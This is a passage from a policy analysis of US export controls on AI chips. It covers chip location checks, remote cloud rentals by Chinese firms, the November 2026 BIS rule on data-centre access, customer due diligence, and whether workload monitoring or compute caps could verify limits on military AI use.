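Whether this suspicion harms the US depends on what the controls are for. David Sacks, who favours chip sales to China, would presumably see each lost customer as a lost source of influence, while McGuire, who opposes those sales, would presumably welcome the loss. The same suspicion among companies in India or Brazil would be more clearly harmful, because the US wants them to buy American chips.

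The requirement would also create a problem for licensed H200s in China. The amendment covers chips exported to any foreign country, so these chips would need to be checked too. A ping showing that such a chip was in China would not show whether there had been a violation, since the chip is supposed to be there. An audit could confirm that the licensed buyer still had it, but the Chinese government would have to let the auditors in.

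### Critics who find the bill too weak

Rehman objects that the deadlines have become far too long for a technology that changes as quickly as AI, and suspects that SIA lobbying was responsible. Since the deadlines are only maximums, Rehman wants the public to press Commerce to act sooner. Rehman also points out that inspections are only one of several options, so Commerce could satisfy the law without physically inspecting any chips.

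The bill's flexibility addresses most of the industry's objections but makes the outcome harder to predict. A Commerce Secretary who favoured strict enforcement could require pings everywhere, random inspections in Southeast Asia and a complete registry, while one who wanted to help exporters could accept periodic audits and company statements and never create the registry. Both could claim to be following the Act. The Super Micro case suggests how much this choice matters, because prosecutors allege that replica servers were used to help deceive the company's own auditors.

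The duty to report a suspected diversion was also weakened in June 2026. The final rule "may include" it but no longer has to. Without that duty, a company might know for months that 500 chips had stopped responding and have no specific obligation under the Act to tell BIS. The general ban on knowingly helping a violation would still apply, but the chips' failure to respond rarely proves by itself that anyone knew of a violation.

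In May 2025 Foster proposed something much stronger, telling Reuters that regulators should not only track chips but also prevent them from starting up without a proper licence. One way to do this would be an operating licence that expires. For instance, the chip would need a new signed code every 90 days, and its protected hardware would not run without one. Staff could bring the code in on a memory stick, so a bank could keep its computers offline.

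An operating licence would address the biggest gap in ping-based checks, because even a disconnected chip would stop working once its licence expired. Sixteen smuggled chips in a PLA laboratory would become useless within 90 days, even if BIS never learned where they were. To keep using the chips, the PLA would have to defeat their security or find a lawful owner willing to pass on valid codes for them.

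The risks would also be much greater. A fault in the licensing system could shut down hospitals and banks that had done nothing wrong, and a thief who obtained the signing key could keep smuggled chips running. Every foreign customer would depend on continued permission from the United States or an American company, which is what Chinese officials say they fear. Existing chips might need new hardware to enforce the limit securely. Neither the July 2025 draft nor the June 2026 amendment would direct Commerce to require such licences.

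## How does cloud access get round controls on where chips are?

A cloud customer uses a chip remotely, so the chip stays where its owner installed it and passes every location check, even if the customer is a company that could not legally buy it. US law mostly allowed such rentals until November 19, 2026, when BIS began to require a licence for supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The requirement starts at the equivalent of 758 H100s, which is far more than almost any documented order from a Chinese military laboratory.

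### Why a rented chip passes every check

In the earlier example of 32 H200s near Johor Bahru, an engineer in China opens an encrypted connection to the rack, uploads a program and data, starts the job and logs off. A landmark server in Singapore times only the messages between itself and a chip, so it keeps getting replies within a millisecond or two. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would record that the chips were busy, which is normal in a commercial data centre.

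Distance hardly hinders an engineer who trains a model on chips in another country. A signal takes at least 26 milliseconds to travel from Shenzhen to Singapore and back over fibre, which makes no difference to a training run that lasts for weeks. The 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used to train V3 would fill about 60 terabytes at four bytes each, and a connection of 10 gigabits per second could carry them in about 13 hours. The finished model's 671 billion weights, at one byte each, would reach China over the same connection in about nine minutes.

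Export law does little to stop a Chinese company from training a model abroad on American chips, then bringing the weights home to run on Chinese ones. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of some advanced models under a separate classification, 4E091, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule removes that classification.

### Chinese customers in Southeast Asia

The Wall Street Journal described one such operation in June 2025. Four engineers from a Chinese AI company had flown from Beijing to Malaysia that March, each with 15 hard drives of training data in a suitcase. The company had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. It had first worked through a subsidiary in Singapore, but as checks there became stricter, it registered a Malaysian company with an offshore parent and three Malaysian citizens as directors.

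In November 2025 the same newspaper traced about 2,300 Blackwell chips to Indonesia. Aivres, an American server builder partly owned by a Chinese company on the Entity List, had sold 32 racks for about $100 million to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat. Indosat already had a customer for them, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech. Indosat has no Chinese parent, so Aivres needed no licence to supply it at the time. INF Tech rented the chips, so it could use them without any smuggling.

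Megaspeed, the Singaporean neocloud at the centre of the smuggling investigation, is harder to interpret. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang, helped arrange $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. Investigators have focused on chips that may have gone to China, but the chips that stayed in Southeast Asia could also have served Chinese customers remotely.

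Corporate records connect Megaspeed to Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer and network equipment to Apex, a Singaporean company that Alibaba owns. The agreement dates from June 2024 and was still active in November 2026. It gives Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix does not meet certain obligations.

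The short-seller Culper Research went further, alleging that Alibaba may have sent billions of dollars through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips. Culper stood to gain if Nvidia's share price fell. The pledge does not show how much money changed hands. It is consistent with Alibaba having paid in advance for computing power, but it could also secure an ordinary commercial debt.

Malaysia's trade ministry has been working with customs to find out whether Speedmatrix sent any chips out of the country, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix* (2026). Customs records can help with this, but they would not show who logged in to chips that stayed in Malaysia.

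On November 23 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, its parent company and its Malaysian and Thai subsidiaries to its trade blacklist. According to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed* (2026), reporters found Megaspeed's Singapore office empty and its registered Thai address to be a two-desk room in a shared workspace. A supplier could have noticed the empty office before shipping billions of dollars' worth of hardware, though it proves little about a company whose business is in data centres elsewhere.

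Blacklisting mainly stops new deliveries. Chips already in place still need a building, power and cooling, which a neocloud often rents. Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that Malaysia had advised data centres to cut their links with the blacklisted firms, and that the operator DayOne had cut ties with Speedmatrix by December 3. Such pressure on data centre operators can interrupt a neocloud's chip rental business even when no chip crosses a border.

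### Why renting was not an export

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to the EAR, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The customer receives the results of a calculation, while the controlled item stays with its owner. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS treated software similarly, so a foreigner who used a program on an American server but could not download it had not received an export.

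Letting companies rent computing power without an export licence made sense when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software. It became a serious gap after October 2022, because a Chinese company that needed a licence to buy one H100 could rent thousands without one. The main exceptions were for suppliers who knew they were supporting military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. BIS stressed these exceptions in its May 2025 statement on training AI models.

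The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, would allow Commerce to require a licence for the use of a chip over a network as well as for its delivery. BIS takes most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The bill would add remote access to that list. Commerce would still have to decide which customers and quantities to cover. The bill is not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders agreed in December to attach to the defence bill.

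On May 31, BIS published guidance on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), but it did not close the gap. According to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau* (2026), the guidance restated a licence requirement from November 2023 that exporters had become unsure of after BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule.

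The guidance covered only deliveries. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could not receive 2,000 Blackwell chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a nearby company with no Chinese owner.

### The November 2026 rule

BIS closed much of this gap with the interim final rule that took effect on November 19. According to a BIS press release (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. The rule refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

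The rule adds a new section to the EAR, 744.24, which controls the chips according to what a data centre will do with them, instead of simply declaring remote access to be an export. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. This applies to data centres anywhere abroad, including Norway and Malaysia.

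The rule covers chips that have already arrived because the EAR's definition of a transfer includes a change of end use within one country. If a Malaysian operator starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold, it needs a licence even though no chip has moved. Morrison Foerster explains that this applies whether or not the operator took part in the original export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule considerably narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing but does not wholly overturn it.

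The approach leaves at least one apparent gap. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia seems to fall outside section 744.24, because the EAR's terms "export", "reexport" and "transfer (in-country)" do not apply to a chip that stays in the United States. Other restrictions could still apply to the company. The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS a more direct way to cover such customers.

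Operators that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". That would be a serious threat to a neocloud that needs Nvidia's next generation of chips, but a weaker one to a company that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements are open to dispute. Companies can comment on the rule until January 19, 2027.

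The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications under the new section case by case, whereas it presumes denial when a Chinese-owned company wants to install the same chips at its own site abroad. BIS could therefore approve the rental of chips whose purchase it would refuse. One reason might be that a cloud provider can cut off a customer, while a seller cannot take back a chip.

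BIS has also threatened governments. It will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and possible consequences include import restrictions and stricter licensing. These measures could cost Malaysia or Thailand far more than the business of a few neoclouds is worth.

### What stays below the threshold

The H100 and H200 each have a TPP of 15,832, so a data centre can supply up to 757 of either without exceeding the threshold. For B200s, the limit is about 333.

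The total appears to include all of a data centre's customers from the embargoed countries. If so, forty Chinese firms with 20 H100s each would put the data centre over the limit. The rule also adds together "linked" data centres, which share resources, balance work between them and copy data as a single system. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment on how BIS will calculate these totals.

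The table compares the size of some of the rentals and orders described so far with the threshold. It does not show whether the rule would have applied, because not all of them took place abroad.

| Customer | Chips | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, through Indosat | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | About 7 times |
| ByteDance, through Nscale | Over 2,000 B200s | About 6 times |
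| Chinese AI company in Malaysia | About 2,400, if each server held eight H100-class chips | About 3 times |
| PLA laboratory, May 2025 request | 16 H100s | 2 percent |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, cybersecurity school | 16 H200s | 2 percent |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University, another institute | 24 A100s | 1 percent |

The rule would cover all three commercial rentals but none of the three orders with military ties. Of the military orders in the procurement studies, perhaps only the National University of Defense Technology's cluster of 474 computers would have exceeded the threshold, and only if most of the computers held several advanced chips.

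The licence requirement depends on where the customer is headquartered and on the number of chips, not on whether the purpose is military. This makes it easier to enforce against ByteDance than a ban on military use would be, but it also means a naval institute renting 50 chips attracts no more attention under section 744.24 than a games company renting the same number.

Other rules can still forbid the institute's rental. Section 744.21 may apply to the original shipment if the exporter knew of the military use. BIS could also ban military customers as a condition of the licences that exporters now need for Malaysia and the four other high-risk countries. Companies with US headquarters need only file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). All of these rules rely on someone finding out who the customer is.

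The threshold also permits substantial training. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with 2,048 H800s, 757 H100s could train a model like V3 in about 22 weeks. Training a model that requires 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than 12 years on the same chips. The limit is therefore well suited to stopping Chinese developers from training the largest models on a single rented cluster, but a customer willing to wait several months could still train a smaller model that the PLA would find useful.

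The exemption for recommendation systems could allow much more. ByteDance recommends videos to a huge number of people and could have a good claim to it. But the same chips can rank videos one week and train a language model the next. BIS would need records of what the customer ran, or an audit of its work, to tell which the chips are doing.

### Knowing the customer

Cloud companies enforce these limits through know-your-customer checks, which banks developed to detect money laundering. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that provide computing power for advanced AI to run these checks. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers' identities and report some large training runs. The Biden administration left office without finalizing it.

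To check a customer thoroughly, the provider confirms that it legally exists, identifies its directors and traces its owners to the ultimate parent. The provider compares these names with the Entity List and the MEU List. It also asks what the customer wants the chips for and whether the order fits its business. After the contract begins, the provider can look at where payments and logins come from, and whether the customer is reselling access.

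The November rule calls for "robust due diligence", including on any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China requires buyers to use "rigorous" procedures against unauthorised remote access, according to the Federal Register. Neither phrase specifies how many layers of ownership a small cloud company should investigate, or what it should do if an offshore registry keeps the owners' names secret.

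The checks work best when the connection is documented. ByteDance's subsidiary Spring provided most of Nscale's revenue, so Nscale had every opportunity to learn who owned Spring. The owner of the Malaysian company with three local directors and an offshore parent would be harder to identify. A determined customer could go further and have a local businessman own the company outright and privately agree to pass on the computing power.

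Intermediaries can also make it hard to tell who is using the chips. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had gone through a Chinese reseller to get an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s, spending 200,000 yuan (about $28,000). If a reseller combines the work of 30 customers in one account, the cloud company may see a single client with a varied workload. The location of a login is also weak evidence of where the user is, because the user can connect through a computer in another country.

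A customer can also divide its work among providers. Three unconnected providers could each supply 700 H100s without exceeding the threshold or necessarily knowing about the others. The customer would then have 2,100 chips, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3. It could use them to run finished models, test many small ones or simulate missile parts. Training one large model across all three sites would be much harder, because the chips must constantly exchange results. If the customer connected the sites for this, the sites might count as linked data centres, but BIS would first have to discover the connection.

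These methods exploit the knowledge standard as well as the provider's limited information. A provider that ignores obvious warning signs can be liable, but one deceived by a well-prepared front company may have done nothing wrong. Providers also have a financial incentive to accept customers. A central record of large rentals would let BIS notice the same owner or payment account at several providers, which no single provider could do.

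Nvidia can set stricter conditions for neoclouds than the law requires, because they depend on it for their next chips. But it has not always been demanding, and Bloomberg reported that it approved Megaspeed within four days of the company's creation in 2023. Nvidia's new requirement that foreign neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence should help it track the hardware, but limits on a neocloud's Chinese business are harder to enforce remotely. The software's data do not identify the customer, so Nvidia would have to rely on the neocloud's contracts and accounts.

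### Would customers go elsewhere?

One argument for regulating cloud access is that if the United States refuses to sell a Chinese company 2,000 Blackwell chips because of what it might train on them, letting the company rent the same chips in Johor defeats much of the purpose. Renting can even be better than buying for a short project. Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school rented 16 H200s for seven months for about 882,000 yuan, roughly what the university later paid to buy two.

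The EAR apply to a Malaysian or Emirati company that rents out Nvidia chips just as they do to an American one. Opponents argue that customers will simply move to providers outside American control, but switching to a foreign provider helps them less than this suggests. To get around the EAR, a customer needs a provider that has non-American chips or is willing to break the rules.

Huawei is the obvious alternative, and it would welcome the business. For now its output is small and its chips are slower, so most customers who switched would lose significant computing power. That could change over several years, particularly if neoclouds in Southeast Asia decided that Chinese chips came with fewer conditions. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project that would use Huawei's chips, but the government distanced itself from the announcement a day later, which suggests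 both interest in the chips and fear of Washington's reaction.

More troublingly, customers who can no longer rent may buy smuggled chips. A lawful rental leaves contracts and payment records and can be ended by the provider within minutes, while a smuggled server in Shenzhen has no such records and no provider to shut it off. If customers responded to the rule by replacing every rented chip with a smuggled one, the United States would lose information and gain nothing. A complete shift is unlikely, because a company like ByteDance has international business to protect and tens of thousands of chips are hard to hide. A military laboratory that needs 16 chips has fewer such worries, but the rule does not stop it from renting them.

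The economic costs fall largely on countries that host data centres. Three days before BIS released the rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that, according to bankers, about half of the financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia had stalled. The Megaspeed investigation and the expectation of new controls had already frightened lenders. Some of those projects may have depended on Chinese tenants, and if so, the rule's supporters partly want them to lose financing. Others would have served local companies, which now have to wait for chips while BIS decides whether the data centre's operator knows its customers.

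## Can anyone verify that chips are not used for military work?

Nobody can yet verify a general ban on military use of AI chips, and better measuring equipment alone would not change that. An auditor can estimate how much computation a cloud customer received, and can often use a sensor to determine whether a chip is training a model or running one. But these measurements could not distinguish a shipping company from a navy if both ran the same model on the same chips for the same number of hours. Inspectors can sometimes prove that a particular customer did military work, but it is much harder to prove that no customer did.

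### Checking what customers declare

The simplest check compares a customer's stated plans for the chips with its known business. Avellar and Grunewald propose a version in which the customer declares its line of business, its planned workloads and where it will run them. An auditor with local expertise then compares the declaration with company registers, annual reports and financial statements. The auditor would question, for example, a small biology laboratory's order for enough chips to train a large language model.

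This check establishes only that the declared use is plausible. Avellar and Grunewald call the method relatively established and not invasive, because it relies mostly on public records. They rate its effectiveness as low, meaning a moderately resourced adversary could defeat it when it is used alone. A military buyer could set up a front company in a business that needs a lot of computing, such as film animation. Even an honest declaration can be incomplete, since a company that sells maps to tourists may also sell them to an artillery unit. The check is therefore best used for customers in low-risk countries or alongside other methods.

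### Counting the computation

A compute provisioning audit checks how much computing a cloud provider supplied to each customer. The provider collects its billing records, its logs of which chips it assigned to whom and any measurements of how busy they were. It then calculates:

computation (FLOP) = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that chips achieve in practice. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, and each has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about the same as an H200. At 40 percent utilisation, the total is 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 10²⁴ FLOP. That is just under a third of what DeepSeek used to train V3. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the customer would have to run the same chips for almost eight years.

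Utilisation is the least certain of the four numbers, because a bill shows how long a customer had the chips but not how heavily it used them. The provider can assume a typical value or estimate one from power consumption. An auditor who trusts neither can assume 100 percent, which gives a maximum of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about twice that if the customer used 8-bit numbers. Either maximum would show that the customer had not used these chips for a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But the total would not show whether the model was trained to forecast container traffic or to plan missile strikes.

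Avellar and Grunewald rate these audits as novel, relatively invasive and of medium effectiveness. Customers can split their work among providers, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud. They also warn that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

The proposal predates the November 2026 rule on remote access, which gives such audits an immediate use. The rule limits computing capacity rather than total computation over time, so an auditor would rely less on the formula than on the assignment logs, which show how many chips Chinese customers had at once.

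### What a chip could reveal about its work

Measuring a chip's power draw reveals more about its use than a bill does. During training, a chip regularly updates the model's weights, which changes its power draw in a recognisable way. Running a finished model, known as inference, has no such step. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to it.

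They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by 28 to 69 percent. Software trained on examples of evasion detected three of the disguises at least 99 percent of the time, even when those examples did not include the disguise being tested. The fourth disguise mixed small updates to a few added weights with ordinary inference, and the software detected it only 48 to 88 percent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised the detection rate to at least 98 percent.

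Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, a method that needs no examples of cheating. The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but at that rate 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

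The method also depends on an honest recording of the permitted work. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, the system stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether and gave no sign of a problem. Both studies tested a single H200, so they are good evidence that the signal exists, but their results may not hold in a data centre full of different chips. An inspector would need access to the building to attach a probe. Chips have their own power sensors, but the operator controls the software that reads them and could forge the results.

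Mechanisms built into the chip could report more. O'Gara and colleagues describe ways to report how much computation a training run used, which data went into it and which techniques the developer applied, without exposing the model. The H100 already has counters for its operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, not to prevent the owner from altering them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table combines some of its ratings with those of Avellar and Grunewald.

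| Tool | What it can establish | Published rating |
|---|---|---|
| Line-of-business check | Whether the declared use is plausible | Relatively established; low effectiveness |
| Compute provisioning audit | How much computing a provider supplied | Novel; medium effectiveness |
| Workload classification from a provider's data | Whether chips were probably training a model | Deployable with cooperative providers; near-term against evasion |
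| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Requires research and development |
| Workload attestation | Which code, data or model a chip ran | Requires research and development |
| Proof of training | Whether a model came from the declared training process | Requires research and development |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites estimates that leading chip companies could take 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it could take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. Purely mathematical proofs that a computation was done as claimed are also at an early stage. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) measured the overhead of such proofs for inference, light adaptation of existing models and training, but only on a small scale.

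### Why these measurements do not show purpose

The case against verifying a ban on military use can be set out in four steps:

1. Tools for monitoring computing measure how much a chip has computed, where it is, who holds it and perhaps what kind of computation it ran.
2. A use is military because of its purpose.
3. The same model, doing the same computation, can serve a civilian or a military purpose.
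4. These tools therefore cannot directly verify a ban on military use.

A model that finds ships in satellite images might help a port authority predict when berths will be free, or help a targeting cell (a military team that selects what to attack) follow an enemy's supply ships. Both could give the model the same images and receive the same coordinates. They differ in what they do with the coordinates, possibly hours later and far from the chip.

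In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose placing a secure processor beside each AI chip to check what the chip does. But they think a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, "much less what the purpose of the drone is".

This problem predates AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control depends on how easily inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses of a technology, and on how far the armed forces and the civilian economy share it. A missile silo is easy to recognise and has no civilian use, whereas a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Nuclear technology is shared too, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that inspectors can monitor nuclear facilities and physical flows of material. A data centre is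 also a physical facility, but the same machines inside it can do both military and civilian work.

The third step does not hold for every model, however. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to identify the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. A port authority would have little use for such a model, so an inspector who found the dataset on a cluster would have strong evidence of a military project. If a chip could prove which data it had processed, it might reveal the project without an inspector. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a treaty could restrict specialised military models by limiting the use of weapons data in training.

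Such a rule would need a definition of weapons data, which is difficult to write because news archives also contain many photographs of warships. A developer could also train a general ship detector on civilian pictures in the monitored data centre, then add the military data on a workstation elsewhere. Baker and colleagues concede that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military applications. Checks on data could therefore expose some military projects but not rule out others.

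Inspectors could test the finished model instead of the chips. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by a user's intent or by a system's immediate capability to cause harm, and would measure capability with regularly updated tests. These tests would identify a small but dangerous model that a chip count would miss. But they could not distinguish the port from the targeting cell, because their models have the same capability. A ban based on capability alone would have to cover the port's model too.

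### Can users and sites stand in for purpose?

Inspectors may be able to infer what chips are used for from who owns them, where they are and what they are connected to. If an air force owns the chips, keeps them on a base and connects them to its command network, their use is almost certainly military. The export rules on military end users already rely on this reasoning. Aarne and Petrie think governments may often be satisfied if their intelligence agencies can identify the relevant military sites, which would make checks on civilian chips unnecessary.

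Verification works best where the armed forces use their own names and buildings. For example, a PLA laboratory requested 16 H100s in a public document. Location checks would add little by themselves, because pings usually can't locate a chip precisely enough to distinguish a base from the city around it. An inspector or a landmark server inside the base could make that distinction, but either would need the host's permission.

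Knowing who uses the chips, and where, also may not reveal whether the work is military. A military hospital's chips may only be used to read X-rays. More seriously, civilian companies can do military work on civilian premises, so an inspector would have to watch all of the PLA's many contractors and their subcontractors. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that some dangerous military applications may not be tied to any easily detected site. For instance, a team planning cyberattacks needs only an ordinary office and a cloud account.

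If a government enforces a ban by looking for uniformed personnel and military bases, the military it targets has a reason to move the work to contractors. The military can also evade network monitoring. Regular traffic between a commercial data centre and a military network would be good evidence of military use, but a courier can carry a finished model to the base on a disk.

People are a better source of evidence about what chips are used for, because an engineer may know a project's purpose. Three of the six approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. All three have precedents, and governments could begin using them with little preparation. However, Baker and colleagues consider their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.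 Thousands of people may work on a large commercial cluster, but a missile laboratory with 16 chips needs only a handful, all of whom could face prison for talking. Although a witness can confirm a suspicion, a lack of witnesses is therefore only weak evidence that no violation occurred.

### Why a limit on large training runs is easier to check

Inspectors can enforce a cap on the size of training runs without knowing what a model is for, because they measure the same quantity that the rule limits. If no run may exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit applies whether the model is for a port or a navy.

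*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could enforce a cap through compute accounting. A data centre records everything its chips do. Inspectors check the records, for example by repeating some of the work in another data centre that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that the remaining unexplained chip time is too little for anyone to have broken the cap.

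Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips like those in the audit example. Over 90 days at 40 percent utilisation, they could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If inspectors confirm 95 percent of the work, the other 5 percent could account for at most 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3.9 × 10²⁴ if the chips doing it somehow ran at full speed. Both figures are well below the cap, so the inspectors can rule out a violation in that data centre during that period. But they cannot rule out small military training runs, because 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to repeat the military training of ChatBIT, the Chinese researchers' chatbot, about 130,000 times.

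Even a cap would be difficult to verify against a determined government. The government could spread a training run across many sites, so Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors might have to monitor relatively small data centres. They also say that most of the methods they examined need years of research before they can be used. One of the more promising ideas is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could exchange enough data with the outside world to answer users' questions but not enough to join a large training run efficiently.

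A cap also becomes less useful as developers learn to build better models with less computation. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that training computation is sensible to monitor for now, because large runs need visible amounts of chips and power, but that it is not a permanent measure of capability. Models can also gain new abilities by using more computation on each answer, without a new training run.

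Researchers disagree about how much a limit on computing would restrain military AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) hypothesises that computing power corresponds more closely to particular risks in military systems than in AI generally, and proposes an international monitoring system similar to those for nuclear material. Gupta and Reddie argue against using computing as a measure of military risk, citing the small models that Ukraine's forces run on cheap edge chips. Their example comes from an actual war, while the opposing claim is still a hypothesis. But even if a limit did not affect target recognition on drones, it could still slow the development of large models for planning campaigns or finding software flaws.

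A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, rejects the comparison with arms control. It argues that treating AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap is a "category error", because AI is a general-purpose capability. This is a strong objection to a treaty on military AI, but a weaker one to a cap on training runs, which limits computation without requiring anyone to decide which models are weapons.

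### From export controls to a mutual agreement

Export controls are one-sided. The United States sets conditions that foreign buyers accept to get the chips, and nobody inspects the Pentagon's data centres in return. Under a mutual agreement, the United States and China would each have to let the other check its computing. Baker and colleagues suggest that if governments could verify how exported chips were used, they might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Avellar and Grunewald see export enforcement as a chance to test methods that later agreements could adopt.

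Methods based on random sampling and the speed of light work the same way for any inspector, but China would be unlikely to accept landmark servers run by Nvidia or a chip registry held by BIS. The United States would not want Chinese monitoring devices in its own clusters. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries could design the security hardware together. Alternatively, each could supply its own security processor, and the system would lock if the two processors gave different results.

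In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues estimated how well governments could verify several kinds of agreement. They deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including that armed forces would use AI for secret work.

| Agreement | If implemented today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing AI chips with another country | Verifiable, if the sender tolerates the risk of misuse | The same |
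| Regulating computations in data centres | Not verifiable | Verifiable |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing chips is the closest of these to the H200 sales, and Harack and colleagues expect misuse by the recipient to remain the main obstacle in that case. They are optimistic about data centres only for rules, such as a cap on training, that inspectors can turn into checks on a computation, and not for rules about what a customer will eventually do with the result.

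Weapons get the worst ratings because they are both mobile and secret. For example, governments might want to assure each other that their drones require a human to approve each attack. Aarne and Petrie think secure hardware could help, but they call the idea speculative. They ask how a treaty could stop an army from replacing the monitored chip with an unrestricted one once a war began, and how foreign inspectors could check the installation without learning too much about the drone.

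Secrecy also complicates inspections of data centres. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cite a trade-off that Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman identified in arms control generally, which is that the openness a country needs to prove its compliance may also show a rival where it is vulnerable. Daley applies this to an imagined agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a certain size. The same cluster might serve commercial customers, intelligence analysts and military programmes. While checking the size of a run, inspectors could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power.

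A government that fears such leaks will release less data, which leaves the other side with more doubts and more reason to demand access. Daley proposes equipment that would release only the answer to an agreed question and let the inspected country see exactly what it released. Whether the equipment would be secure against a rival state is still conjecture.

Better equipment would not settle how much doubt is acceptable, either. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number came from a technical calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections.

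Secret military sites are the hardest case. Suppose two countries agree to the cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, and one hides 5,000 chips in a bunker. Its declared data centres could pass every check while the hidden chips reached the cap in about two months. The other country would have to find the chips through factory records, satellite images, electricity use or spies. If it asked to inspect the bunker, the owner could refuse and plausibly claim that the site also held war plans and codes, and the refusal would not prove a violation.

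Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that inspectors can visit a data centre without entering a command post. But armed forces will want some computing inside their secure sites, and an agreement would probably have to exempt it. A small exemption might be tolerable under a cap on training, since 500 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. It would be a bigger problem under a ban on military use, because the exempted computing could be used for the work the ban was meant to stop.
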